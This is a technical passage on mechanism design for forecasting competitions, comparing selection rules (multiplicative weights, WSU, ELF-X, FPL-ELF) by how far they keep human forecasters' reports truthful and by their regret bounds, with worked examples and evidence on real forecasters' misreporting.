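So she multiplies the odds she believes in by $v_1/v_0$. In the earlier example, two rivals both report 0, her belief is 0.5 and $\eta=0.1$, which makes $v_1$ about 0.228 and $v_0$ about 0.220. The ratio is 1.033, so she reports 0.508 instead of 0.5.

Frongillo and colleagues show that $v_1/v_0$ always lies between $e^{-3\eta}$ and $e^{3\eta}$, and conclude that the best report is within $4\eta$ of belief. They state this for $\eta$ below 1/4, although the last step of the proof, as printed, needs $\eta$ below 1/9. (They also print one constant, $\alpha$, inconsistently, but the $4\eta$ bound doesn't depend on it.)

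The balance equation fixes the last step. Multiplying odds by $e^x$ moves a probability by at most $x/4$, so a factor of $e^{3\eta}$ moves the report by at most $0.75\eta$. For multiplicative weights, the ratio stays between $e^{-2\eta}$ and $e^{2\eta}$, because her own total and her rivals' totals each contribute at most a factor of $e^{\eta}$. This lowers the bound to $\eta/2$.

These two smaller figures are not in the 2021 paper, but they give a better idea of how much misreporting to expect. With $\eta=0.1$, a belief of 0.5 and very many rivals who all report 0, the best report is about 0.526. The $\eta/2$ bound allows reports up to 0.55, and the published bound allows reports up to 0.9.

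### Every later selection, with any round weights

A forecaster doesn't know the other outcomes when she reports. But for every combination of them, a report above $p+4\eta$ gives her a lower chance of selection than $p+4\eta$ does, so it lowers her average chance too. This step assumes she believes the events are independent, because $p$ has to be the same in every combination. Since the comparison holds whatever her rivals report, the higher report is dominated. The argument for reports below $p-4\eta$ is the same.

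Once her report is above $p+4\eta$, raising it further lowers her expected chance in every later selection. The round weights are nonnegative, so the weighted sum of these chances also falls as long as at least one weight is positive. The proof uses no other property of the weights. It does not depend on how the weights of round $t$ compare with those of an earlier round, so it still holds when her preferences change between rounds.

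The weights can still affect her choice within the permitted range, because $v_1/v_0$ may differ between later selections. A next-round forecaster and a geometric one with the same belief may therefore report slightly differently.

For Dana, this difference disappears in round 2. An honest report matches her rival's 0.3 and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so $v_1=v_0$ and an honest report satisfies the balance equation exactly. This holds for selection in round 3 and, whatever the outcome of the round-3 event, for selection in round 4. With any $\eta$ below 0.5, Dana therefore reports exactly 0.3 whether her preferences are next-round, two-round or present-biased. At $\eta=0.1$, gambling with a report of 0.47 would lower her chance of selection in round 3 by about 0.07 percentage points. In round 3, where she believes 0.9 and her rival reports 0.5, her best report is about 0.9001.

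### Which kinds of smoothing work

Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar bound for any follow-the-regularised-leader rule whose penalty keeps $v_1/v_0$ (or its equivalent) close to 1. A common alternative penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, doesn't meet their condition. With two forecasters, that rule never selects a forecaster who is $1/\eta$ points or more behind. Suppose $\eta=0.1$, and a forecaster is 10.1 points behind a rival who reports 0 for the next event. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores a full point and she has no chance of selection, whatever she reported. If it happens, a higher report gives her a better chance. She therefore does best to report 1, however unlikely she thinks the event is.

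The organiser can also smooth the rule by adding random noise to each total and selecting the highest result. The 2021 paper proves that this keeps reports close to belief when the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. Noise with an average size of $4/\gamma$ points keeps undominated reports within $\gamma$ of belief, so an average size of 200 points keeps them within 0.02. The proof fails for normally distributed noise. A normal curve falls away faster and faster in its tails, so the further behind a forecaster is, the greater her relative gain from making her score more variable.

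### How far a decision can be from the plan

The published theorem covers only the reports a forecaster makes, but the argument also applies to the reports she plans. The following corollary is derived here and isn't in the paper. Suppose that in round $t$ she plans a report for a later round $u$, and that she gives positive weight in round $t$ to some selection after round $u$. If the planned report is more than $4\eta$ from her belief, moving it closer improves her chance at that selection and harms none of the others, so the plan is dominated. When round $u$ arrives, the report she makes is also within $4\eta$ of the same belief. Hence

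$$|\text{plan}-\text{decision}|\;\le\;|\text{plan}-p|+|p-\text{decision}|\;\le\;8\eta$$

(With the smaller bound of $\eta/2$ on each part, the total is $\eta$.)

The next-round forecaster doesn't meet the condition, since the later entries in her list can't affect the only selection she values. If she believes 0.3 and has written down 1, her decision will differ from her plan by about 0.7, however small $\eta$ is. With three rounds of reports, this is what the plans made in round 1 can contain:

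| Forecaster | Planned report for round 2 | Planned report for round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-round | Anything | Anything |
| Two-round | Within $4\eta$ of belief | Anything |
| Equal weights, final round only, geometric or present-biased | Within $4\eta$ of belief | Within $4\eta$ of belief |

Real reversals of preference can still occur under multiplicative weights, but they change a report by at most $8\eta$. If the forecaster later decides on a report that differs from the one in an undominated plan by more than $8\eta$, she had no stake in that report when she planned it.

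### Regret against beliefs

With $n$ forecasters and $T$ rounds, a standard result for multiplicative weights limits regret against the reports to

$$2\eta T+\frac{\log n}{\eta}$$

for every sequence of outcomes, where log is the natural logarithm. The first term grows with $\eta$ because a high $\eta$ makes the rule overreact to single rounds. The second term shrinks because a low $\eta$ makes it slow to favour the better forecasters.

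To replace reports with beliefs, Frongillo and colleagues use the fact that moving a report changes its quadratic score by at most twice the distance moved. A report within $4\eta$ of belief therefore scores within $8\eta$ of what the belief would have scored. Over $T$ rounds this adds at most $8\eta T$, which gives

$$\text{regret against beliefs}\;\le\;10\eta T+\frac{\log n}{\eta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{\log n/(10T)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{10\,T\log n}$. The theorem holds for all round weights in the model if nobody uses a dominated plan.

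With 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.0048, so every report is within about 0.019 of belief and regret is at most about 960, or 0.096 a round. Of the 960, about 384 is the allowance for misreporting. The total grows only with the square root of $T$, so the regret per round shrinks:

| Rounds (10 forecasters) | $\eta$ | Reports within | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
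| 100 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.0048 | 0.019 | 960 | 0.096 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00048 | 0.0019 | 9,600 | 0.0096 |

Over 100 rounds the guarantee is nearly useless, because regret can't exceed 1 per round anyway. Adding forecasters has a small effect by comparison. Going from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the limit on regret by about 1.7.

The published limit of 960 for 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds also overstates how much strategic behaviour raises the limit. With honest forecasters, the standard result gives about 429. Replacing $4\eta$ with $\eta/2$ in the proof, and adjusting $\eta$ to match, lowers the published limit to about 526.

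The proof requires the reports themselves to be close to belief. A weaker, more common definition of approximate truthfulness requires only that nobody can gain much by misreporting, and an organiser can satisfy it easily. For instance, the organiser could pick a forecaster at random 99% of the time and use the highest-total-score rule otherwise. If Alice believes 0.5 and her rivals report 0.9 and 0.1, exaggerating could then raise her chance of being picked by at most half a percentage point. But her best report would still be above 0.9 or below 0.1.

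### The highest-total-score rule has no such limits

With enough rivals, the highest-total-score rule can make a forecaster's best report almost as far from her belief as possible. Suppose there is one event, she believes its probability is 0.9, 100 rivals report 1 and another reports 0.01. If she reports 1 and the event happens, she shares the win with 100 others, so her chance of winning is 0.9/101, or about 0.9%. Any report between 0.01 and 1 loses whatever happens. A report below 0.01 wins if the event doesn't happen, which gives her a 10% chance.

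Regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if everyone is honest. Suppose one forecaster always believes and reports 1, another always believes and reports 0, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. After every odd round, the first forecaster leads by a point, so the organiser selects her for the next round, and she is wrong. After every even round, the two are tied, and the organiser's next selection is right half the time. Over 10,000 rounds, each forecaster scores 5,000 and the selected reports score 2,500 on average, so the regret is 2,500. For two forecasters, the theorem limits the regret of multiplicative weights to about 527, and on this sequence its regret would be about 3.

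Multiplicative weights compares less favourably in a competition that picks one forecaster at the end. Frongillo and colleagues measure accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. They mention a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, which had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Their theorem for multiplicative weights requires about 196,000 events to pick someone within 0.1 of the best accuracy with 95% probability. The highest-total-score rule would need about 1,800 if everyone were honest.

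Both numbers grow with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, and in that sense the paper finds no loss from strategic behaviour. But a factor of 100 matters to an organiser with 2,278 events. Much of that factor comes from the loose $4\eta$. With $\eta/2$ in the same proof, about 24,500 events are enough, still far more than the contest had.

### Assumptions and extensions

A small $\eta$ weakens the temptation to misreport, but it also shrinks the loss from misreporting. Suppose 10 forecasters have equal chances of selection and $\eta=0.0048$. One who misreports by 0.1 lowers her chance of the next selection by about four in a million. Under the assumption that nobody uses a dominated plan, even this loss rules out the misreport, but a real forecaster's wish to look bold could easily outweigh it. The bound on misreports is the same whatever the round weights, but the loss from exceeding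 it depends on them. A forecaster who cares only about the next round loses about four millionths of a selection, while one who values 10,000 later selections equally loses about 0.04 of a selection and so has a much stronger reason to stay within the bound.

Forecasters may also waste effort looking for the best misreport. By the balance equation, the most a single misreport can add to the chance of any one selection is $\eta^3/16$, or about seven in a billion at $\eta=0.0048$. The organiser can shrink this gain by lowering $\eta$, but then needs more events to identify the best forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues leave open what value of $\eta$ would stop people from strategising in practice.

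Independence between events is a strong assumption for events such as a series of elections in one country. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) relaxes it for a single pick by allowing correlation within blocks of events. If the organiser sets $\eta$ low enough, reports stay within $8k\eta$ of belief, where $k$ is the block size. The bound grows with $k$ because learning the outcome of one event changes what the forecaster expects of the whole block, which can move each total by up to $k$ points instead of one. The number of events needed grows with $k^2$, so blocks of 10 need about 100 times as many events as blocks of one.

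Komiyama and colleagues point to another restriction, which is that in the 2021 definition a forecaster has beliefs about the outcomes but not about her rivals' reports. She may think that a well-informed rival is likely to report a high number exactly when the event is going to happen. For multiplicative weights, this connection is harmless if it stays within a round, because the rivals' scores for that event still lie between 0 and 1 and so $v_1/v_0$ stays within the same limits. But the theorem covers only fixed plans, and the $4\eta$ bound can fail when rivals react to her earlier reports, as the example of the rival who rewarded a report of 0.9 showed.

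The $8\eta$ corollary depends more on unchanging beliefs than the $4\eta$ bound does. If news moves a forecaster's belief from 0.3 to 0.5 between the plan and the decision, her report will move with it. All the bounds assume yes-or-no events and the quadratic score. Frongillo and colleagues expect most of their results to extend to other proper scores that are strongly concave and have a bounded slope. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, doesn't have a bounded slope, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability reported for the actual outcome approaches zero.

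No choice of $\eta$ makes multiplicative weights exactly truthful for people who care about their long-term payoff. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves this for a scheme that pools crowdworkers' judgements of language-model answers. Whenever there are at least two workers and two rounds, some combination of a worker's belief and the others' behaviour lets that worker gain by misreporting in the first round. This is compatible with the $4\eta$ bound, which limits the size of the misreport. An organiser who wants to remove the incentive entirely has to use a different kind of rule.

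## Selection rules that make honesty optimal for every future round

Multiplicative weights does not make honesty exactly optimal because it divides each weight by a total that depends on the outcome. Freeman and colleagues found an update that avoids this division and makes honesty exactly optimal for the next selection. Making honesty optimal for every later selection takes a different method, which uses lotteries and somewhat reduces the organiser's accuracy.

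### The Weighted-Score Update

Let $\pi_i(t)$ be forecaster $i$'s chance of selection in round $t$ and $S_i$ her quadratic score in that round. The Weighted-Score Update, or WSU, sets her next chance to

$$\pi_i(t+1)=\pi_i(t)\Big[1+\eta\Big(S_i-\sum_j \pi_j(t)\,S_j\Big)\Big]$$

Every forecaster starts with the same chance of selection, $1/n$, and $\eta$ is at most 1/2. A forecaster's chance rises if their score beats the weighted average and drops if it falls short. These changes cancel out, so the new chances add up to 1 without rescaling.

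WSU is based on an earlier wagering scheme in which people staked money on their forecasts, and money moved from the less accurate to the more accurate. WSU replaces the money with each forecaster's current chance of selection and stakes a fraction $\eta$ of it each round. If it staked all of it, one bad round could reduce a forecaster's chance to nearly zero, and she might need a long time to recover.

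Her own score also appears in the average, multiplied by $\pi_i(t)$, so the net effect of an extra point is to raise her chance of being selected next round by $\eta\,\pi_i(t)(1-\pi_i(t))$. Both $\eta$ and $\pi_i(t)$ are fixed before she reports, so this increase is the same whether or not the event happens. She therefore maximises her chance by maximising her expected score, which means reporting her belief. In the example where a forecaster with a belief of 0.5 did best to report 0.508 under multiplicative weights, her best report under WSU is exactly 0.5.

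The regret bound has a short proof. The best forecaster's chance starts at $1/n$ and can't exceed 1. In each round, WSU multiplies it by 1 plus $\eta$ times her margin over the weighted average. Because $\log(1+x)\ge x-x^2$ for $x\ge-1/2$, her margins can't add up to more than $\log n/\eta+\eta T$. Their sum is the regret, and choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\log n/T}$ gives

$$\text{regret}\le 2\sqrt{T\log n}$$

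If the forecasters care only about the next selection, they report their beliefs, so this bound also applies to regret against beliefs. For 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, it is about 303, compared with 960 for the published multiplicative weights bound.

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people gave probabilities for National Football League games. Only 302 of the 15,702 participants in the 2018–19 season forecast all 267 games, as did 375 of the 15,140 in 2019–20. From the people who forecast every game, they drew 10 random groups of each size they studied, and ran every rule 50 times on each group. WSU had almost the same regret as the version of multiplicative weights that multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\times\text{loss}$. The exponential version had lower regret than both.

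The experiment was worth doing because the regret bound is weak over a single season. For 10 forecasters, it allows a regret of about 0.19 per game, while always reporting 0.5 gives a loss only 0.25 per game higher than a perfect forecaster's. But the experiment compares the rules only on identical reports. The forecasters made those reports for a contest with a public leaderboard, so we can't use the data to measure how much more honest they would have been under WSU.

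### Honest for one round, dishonest for two

Suppose Dana and one rival compete under WSU with $\eta=0.5$. Both are certain of the round-1 event and report 1, so they enter round 2 with equal chances. In round 2 Dana believes 0.5 and the rival reports 0. In round 3 she is certain that the event will happen, and the rival again reports 0. (This example is constructed for the purpose, like the earlier ones about Dana.)

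If she reports $r$ in round 2, her chance of selection in round 3 is $0.5+0.125(2r-r^2)$ if the event happens and $0.5-0.125r^2$ if it doesn't. The average is $0.5+0.125\,r(1-r)$, which is highest at her honest report, $r=0.5$.

In round 3 she reports 1 and beats the rival by a full point, which adds $0.5\,\pi(3)(1-\pi(3))$ to her chance. This gain is largest, at 0.125, when she and the rival are level, and it shrinks as either pulls ahead. An honest report in round 2 leaves her chance at 0.594 or 0.469, and round 3 then adds 0.1206 or 0.1245. She would do better in round 3 if those two values were closer together. They are $r/4$ apart, so she can bring them closer by moving her report $r$ towards the rival's 0.

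If only the last selection counts, her best report solves $8-18r+3r^2-2r^3=0$, which gives 0.470. If the selections in rounds 3 and 4 count equally, it is 0.485. Her round weights therefore affect her report, and some forecasters depart from their plans:

| Forecaster | Planned in round 1 for round 2 | Reported in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-round | Anything | 0.500 |
| Two-round | 0.500 | 0.485 |
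| Present-biased, $b=0.4$ | 0.485 | 0.491 |
| Geometric, $\delta=0.9$ | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Final round only | 0.470 | 0.470 |

The two-round forecaster plans to report honestly but then doesn't, because she doesn't consider the round-4 selection until round 2. The present-biased forecaster moves closer to honesty, because in round 2 she gives more weight to the next selection, where honesty is best.

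Reporting 0.470 instead of 0.5 raises Dana's chance at the last selection by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. In Freeman and colleagues' counterexample, a forecaster who believes 0.7 gains by reporting 0.699, but with $\eta=0.5$ the gain is about one in a million. They leave open whether WSU can ever produce a large incentive to misreport. The misreport itself can be larger. If ten certain events follow round 2 instead of one, and the rival reports 0 every time, Dana's best round-2 report for the last selection falls to about 0.37. She gains almost nothing from it because by then she is nearly sure to be selected anyway.

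### Truthful for each round separately

Komiyama and colleagues start from forecasters who care only about being selected in one particular future round, whom they call "single-target" experts. This covers every possible set of round weights, because a rule is truthful for all round weights exactly when it is truthful for every single-target expert.

Honesty is optimal under every weighting the model allows exactly when it maximizes a forecaster's chance of selection in each future round taken separately. The per-round condition is necessary because the model allows a forecaster to care about only one round. It is also sufficient, because if no other report can increase any $\pi(s)$, and the weights aren't negative, then no other report can increase the weighted sum $\sum_s c(t,s)\,\pi(s)$. Under WSU, honesty maximizes her chance in the next selection but not in the one after.

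If honesty is also the only best report for each later selection, the rule is strictly truthful for all round weights. The argument that showed a forecaster's plan and decision to be within $8\eta$ of each other under multiplicative weights now shows that they are equal. Any planned or actual report that differs from her belief strictly lowers her chance of being chosen at every selection it can affect, so she reports her belief whenever she values at least one of those selections. A next-round forecaster's planned reports for later rounds are still arbitrary, but she too reports honestly when those rounds come.

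The result also holds for a forecaster who foresees how her own preferences will change. She knows that she will report her belief in the last round, whatever the score and her weights are by then. In the round before, she therefore has no later report to influence, so honesty is again her only best choice, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Under the highest-total-score rule, a sophisticated Dana reported 0.6 for a certain event to keep herself from gambling later, a precaution she would not need under a strictly truthful rule.

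This argument requires honesty to be strictly better than any other report. If an organiser ignores the reports and picks someone at random, the rule is still truthful, because honesty does as well as any other report. But under that rule a forecaster could plan to report 0.2, later report 0.9, and make no mistake either time.

### Lotteries instead of totals

No selection rule without a random draw can be strictly truthful. Once the rivals' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster could make wins in some of the possible outcomes and loses in the rest. There are finitely many such sets of winning outcomes but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same outcomes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves this, then builds its rules from lotteries.

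For a single event, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, selects forecaster $i$ with probability

$$f_i=\frac1n\Big(1+S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S_j\Big)$$

ELF starts each forecaster with an equal chance of winning, then raises or lowers it according to how her score compares with the average of the others' scores. Each additional point she scores raises her chance by $1/n$, so she maximises her chance by maximising her expected score. In the earlier example, Alice reported 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice couldn't win under the highest-total-score rule. Under ELF she has a 38.7% chance whatever the outcome, while Bob and Charlie each average 30.7%. If she exaggerated to 1, her chance would fall to 30.3%.

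With several events, the organiser can average these probabilities across events. The rule stays strictly truthful even when the events are correlated, but no forecaster's chance of being selected can exceed $2/n$, however many events there are. With 10 forecasters, even the best has at most a 20% chance.

The alternative mentioned earlier, I-ELF (for independent events), holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It was called ELF in the 2018 conference version. If the events are independent, its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

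Freeman and colleagues turned I-ELF into a rule for repeated selection by rerunning the lotteries for all past events before each new selection. They had to change the odds slightly because, under the original formula, if one of two forecasters reports 1 and the other 0, whoever is right is certain to win that event's lottery. If both always report 0 or 1, the rule therefore selects the forecaster with the highest total score, and the regret of that rule can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their version, ELF-X, compares each forecaster's score with the average of all the scores, including that forecaster's own. With two forecasters, this limits the better one to a 75% chance of winning any one lottery.

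ELF-X is truthful for every future round, but Freeman and colleagues couldn't prove that it has no regret. On the FiveThirtyEight data its regret per game seemed to shrink, though it did worse than WSU, especially in large groups. They also ran a simulation with 50 forecasters and 2,500 rounds, in which a different group became the most accurate halfway through. ELF-X did worse in the first half and briefly better after the change. Freeman and colleagues suggest that it had been slower to commit to the first group.

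### How FPL-ELF works

Komiyama and colleagues found a version with a proof. They call it FPL-ELF, after "Follow the Perturbed Leader", a family of methods that add random noise to each total and then pick the leader. After each round the organiser goes through these steps:

1. For every event so far, draw one forecaster at random, each with chance $1/n$.
2. Give the drawn forecaster a bad point for that event with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14(1-S)$, where $S$ is her score on it. Nobody else can get a point for that event.
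3. Add up the bad points and select the forecaster with the fewest, using a small random number to break ties.
4. After the next round, throw away all the draws and start again with one more event.

If her name comes up for an event, a perfect score gives her a 50% chance of a bad point and a score of zero gives her a 75% chance. Her report can't affect anyone else's points. A bad point can only hurt her, and it always has some chance of deciding a later selection. She therefore wants to minimise her chance of getting one, which means maximising her expected score.

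In the example where WSU failed, a bad point for the round-2 event lowers Dana's chance by 31.25 percentage points in the final selection and by between 37 and 38 points in the round-3 selection, whether or not the event happens. So her best report for both selections is 0.5, even though they are worth different amounts to her.

The fresh draws in step 4 keep honesty strictly optimal. If the points carried over and Dana knew she was three behind with one round left, she couldn't catch up and would have no reason to be honest.

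Drawing only one forecaster per event also matters. If everyone could get a bad point for the same event, Dana would have to consider how likely she and the rival were to get one together, since that would leave the gap between them unchanged. Komiyama and colleagues prove that honesty can then stop being optimal, even with two forecasters and two rounds.

They use bad points because this makes the leader change less often. With bad points, the leader can lose her place only if her own name comes up, which has a chance of $1/n$. With good points, she could lose it whenever somebody else's name came up. The regret proof works by limiting how often the lead changes. (For the proof, Komiyama and colleagues analyse a version that keeps old draws, which has the same expected regret when the reports are the same.)

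### Belief independence

These guarantees rely on an assumption called belief independence, which means that a forecaster believes the outcome and her rivals' reports in one round are independent of those in other rounds. She can still believe that the outcome and the reports within a round are related, for instance because a rival knows the answer and she doesn't.

The following constructed example for ELF-X violates the assumption. Dana and one rival forecast 201 events. She believes each has a probability of 0.5, and she cares only about the final selection. She thinks that if the first event happens, the rival will report 0.5 on all the others, as she will. If it doesn't happen, she thinks the rival will get all the others exactly right. The first lottery decides the competition only if the other 200 lotteries split evenly, which is about 4.8 times as likely if the first event happens.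 Her score on the first event therefore matters about 4.8 times as much if it happens, so her best report is about 0.83 instead of 0.5. Komiyama and colleagues describe this temptation in general terms, as trying to do well in the cases where the rival will be beatable.

Belief independence also rules out rivals who react to Dana's reports. Under multiplicative weights, the rival who rewarded Dana for reporting 0.9 could raise Dana's chance of the final selection from 0.500 to 0.510. Under ELF-X, the same rival could raise it to 0.605, so exact truthfulness does not reduce this problem.

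A selection rule of this kind makes the repair simpler. In the last round, honesty is the rival's only best report too, so a rival who wants to be selected won't hand out the reward. If Dana trusts the rival to act on that, both can reason backwards to honesty in every round, as long as beliefs are independent across rounds. This removes the small rewards that remained under multiplicative weights.

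### What exactness costs

For $T\ge n$, the expected regret of FPL-ELF is of order $\sqrt{Tn}\,\log T$. Komiyama and colleagues believe that the $\log T$ factor comes from their proof rather than from the rule itself.

| Rule | Round weights covered | Reports | Regret against beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | Next round only | Equal to belief | At most $2\sqrt{T\log n}$ |
| Multiplicative weights | All | Within $4\eta$ of belief | At most $2\sqrt{10\,T\log n}$ |
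| FPL-ELF | All | Equal to belief | Order $\sqrt{Tn}\,\log T$ |

All three bounds grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but the bound for FPL-ELF grows faster with the number of forecasters. Increasing the number of forecasters from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the bounds for WSU and multiplicative weights by about 1.7, and the bound for FPL-ELF by 10. FPL-ELF draws only one forecaster per event, so with 10 forecasters it uses each person's score on about a tenth of the events.

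The constants in the regret bound also matter. One term in Komiyama and colleagues' proof is $16\sqrt{Tn\log n}$, which is already about 7,700 for $n = 10$ forecasters and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. Regret can't exceed 10,000 in that case, so the guarantee is very weak. The bound covers the worst case, though, and the rule may do much better in practice.

A direct comparison shows a smaller difference. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds the best of 10 forecasters leads each of the others by 200 points, built up evenly, and that the typical score is about 0.75. With $\eta$ set as the regret bounds recommend, WSU selects her with probability of about 70% and multiplicative weights with about 22%. FPL-ELF selects her about 14% of the time, when picking at random would do so 10% of the time. (The tighter limit of $\eta/2$ on misreporting would justify a larger $\eta$ for multiplicative weights and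 raise its figure to 39%.)

Exact truthfulness doesn't give forecasters a strong reason to be honest, either. With 10 equally good forecasters and 10,000 past events, someone who misreports one event by 0.1 raises her chance of a bad point by 0.00025 and lowers her chance of the next selection by less than two in a million, an even smaller loss than under multiplicative weights. Exact truthfulness does spare her from studying her rivals in search of a profitable misreport. But multiplicative weights already leaves almost no profitable misreports to find, so an organiser with a few thousand events would probably do better with approximate truthfulness. Similarly, Freeman and colleagues expect that, of their own rules, WSU will work better than ELF-X in practice, even when forecasters look further ahead.

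### When the organiser sees only one report

So far, the organiser has seen everyone's report. Sometimes only the selected forecaster makes one. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives the example of a broadcaster that invites one weather forecaster each day. Computer scientists call this the bandit setting, because a gambler learns about a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", only by playing it. The organiser must sometimes select forecasters who may be poor, to learn how good they are.

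Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to this setting by dividing the observed loss by the forecaster's chance of selection, to compensate for the rounds in which nobody saw her report. The adjusted loss can be very large for a forecaster who is rarely selected, so the organiser must also pick at random some of the time. The resulting rule, WSU-UX, has a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}(n\log n)^{1/3}$. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, constructed sequences of losses on which WSU-UX has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, so a better proof could not have lowered the exponent.

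Zimmert and Marinov found rules that are exactly truthful for next-round forecasters. The best of these have regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$, the same order as the best possible with honest forecasters. In one of their rules, the selected forecaster gives up a share of her weight proportional to her loss, without the division. The organiser then distributes that amount among all the forecasters in proportion to the squares of their weights. Her chance of being selected next is still a linear function of her loss, so the rule is truthful for the next selection.

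Komiyama and colleagues offer FPL-ELF-ε for forecasters with any set of round weights. In a random fraction ε of the rounds, called exploration rounds, the organiser selects a forecaster uniformly at random and keeps her score for the lotteries. In the other rounds, the organiser selects by lottery, using only the scores from exploration rounds. With $\varepsilon=(n/T)^{1/3}$, expected regret is of order $T^{2/3}n^{1/3}\log T$. For 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.1, so about 1,000 rounds go to exploration. The organiser must not reveal whether a round is for exploration until the forecaster has reported, because her report can affect later selections only in exploration rounds.

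Komiyama and colleagues know of no earlier no-regret rule for this setting, even an approximately truthful one, that covers forecasters who look beyond the next round. They also find that if the organiser pays a second, randomly chosen forecaster to report each round, a slight variant of FPL-ELF brings regret back to order $\sqrt{Tn}\,\log T$.

An organiser may also want several forecasters at once, as the Good Judgment Project did. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, study how to select $m$ forecasters per round. They run $m$ copies of a truthful rule for selecting one forecaster and combine the choices. Applying WSU with every possible team treated as one forecaster would also work, but choosing 5 people from 50 gives about 2.1 million teams. Like WSU's guarantee, theirs is limited to forecasters who care only about being chosen in the next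 round.

No one has yet proved that a rule must have this much regret to make honesty optimal for every future round. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that every rule of this kind has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{nT}$, even when the organiser sees all the reports. They also believe that the $T^{2/3}$ dependence is unavoidable when the organiser sees only one report. If the first conjecture is right, regret is larger than with honest forecasters by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, ignoring constants, which is about 2 for 10 forecasters and 12 for 1,000.

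## Evidence on discounting and misreporting by real forecasters

Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest on the US men's college basketball tournament partly by predicting what his rivals would submit. Entrants submitted the probability of each team beating every other team, and the top five entries won prizes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* quotes his account as evidence that real competitors misreport when only the best scores win prizes.

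Landgraf explained his method in an interview, which the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reprints. He built one model of the games and another of his competitors' submissions, then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times. Each competitor could enter two sets of forecasts. Landgraf drew many pairs of entries from the range that was plausible under his first model, and chose the pair that finished in the top five most often. He estimated that this pair had a 25% chance of winning a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his actual best estimates.

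Some of that gain may come from having a second entry rather than from misreporting. Both percentages depend on his model of the competitors, which he trained on submissions from 2015. In 2017 more people scored well than the model predicted, although the fifth-place score was about what he expected. His win is weak evidence about which percentage is more accurate, since a top-five finish is only 1.7 times as likely at 25% as at 15%. Luck matters a lot in this contest. Frongillo and colleagues count 2,278 events, one for each possible pairing of the 68 teams, but a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games, so most of the forecasts were for games that were never played.

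Landgraf had one set of prizes to aim for, so he faced no tradeoff between an early selection and a later one. We need a different setting to see whether forecasters respond to delay.

### When the date of the reward depends on the outcome

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider questions such as whether a huge volcanic eruption will happen in the next 20 years. If one happens next month, the forecaster gets her score then, but if none happens, she waits the full 20 years. An impatient forecaster cares most about the score she could get soon, and she gets a score soon only if an eruption happens, so she has a reason to report too high a probability.

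Their simplest example is a best-of-three series in which one player has already won the first match. That player can win the series in the second match or the third, but can lose it only in the third. Let $p$ be the forecaster's belief that the leading player wins the series, and $q$ the probability that this happens in the second match. The forecaster gets her quadratic score as soon as the series is over. A point after the second match is worth $1+k$ times as much to her as a point after the third, where $k$ is her discount rate. Her best report is

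$$r=\frac{p+qk}{1+qk}$$

With $p=0.5$, $q=0.2$ and $k=0.5$, this comes to about 0.545. The leading player wins early with probability 0.2, wins late with probability 0.3 and loses with probability 0.5. The forecaster gives the early win 1.5 times the normal weight, so the weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and the two wins make up 0.6 of a total of 1.1. If she doesn't discount, or if an early win is impossible, she reports her belief.

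The balance equation for multiplicative weights gives the same answer, except that here a point is worth more after one outcome because she gets it sooner. A point is worth 1.2 on average if the leading player wins and 1 otherwise, so if she believes the odds are even, she reports 1.2 to 1 in the leading player's favor. Misreporting lowers her expected penalty, weighted for delay, only from 0.275 to about 0.273.

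If the question were about the other player, who can lose early but can't win early, she would report too low a probability. Some questions can resolve early either way, such as whether a certain person will be a company's next chief executive. The direction of her misreport then depends on which early outcome she thinks more likely. Hoga and Lehmann also show that a forecaster who forecasts when an event will happen shifts her whole forecast towards earlier dates. If she believes that an event is equally likely at any time in the coming year, and she discounts continuously at a rate of 1 per year, she reports a 62% chance that it happens in the first six months.

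Discounting doesn't have this effect in the 2021 model of Frongillo and colleagues, because its selections follow a fixed schedule. The fifth selection takes place in round 5 whether or not the round-2 event happens, so the forecaster gives it the same weight either way. A selection rule that is strictly truthful for all round weights therefore stays truthful under any kind of discounting.

However, the organiser must also learn the outcomes on schedule. Suppose that an organiser with such a rule asks in round 2 about an event that might happen before the round-3 selection, or only between that selection and the one in round 4. If the organiser counts the score as soon as the outcome is known, an early score affects both selections and a late one affects only the second. Assume that a point raises her chance equally in every selection it affects. A forecaster who values both selections equally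 then treats an early score as worth twice a late one, so $k=1$. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$ she reports 0.583, although she isn't impatient at all. (This example is derived here and isn't in the paper.)

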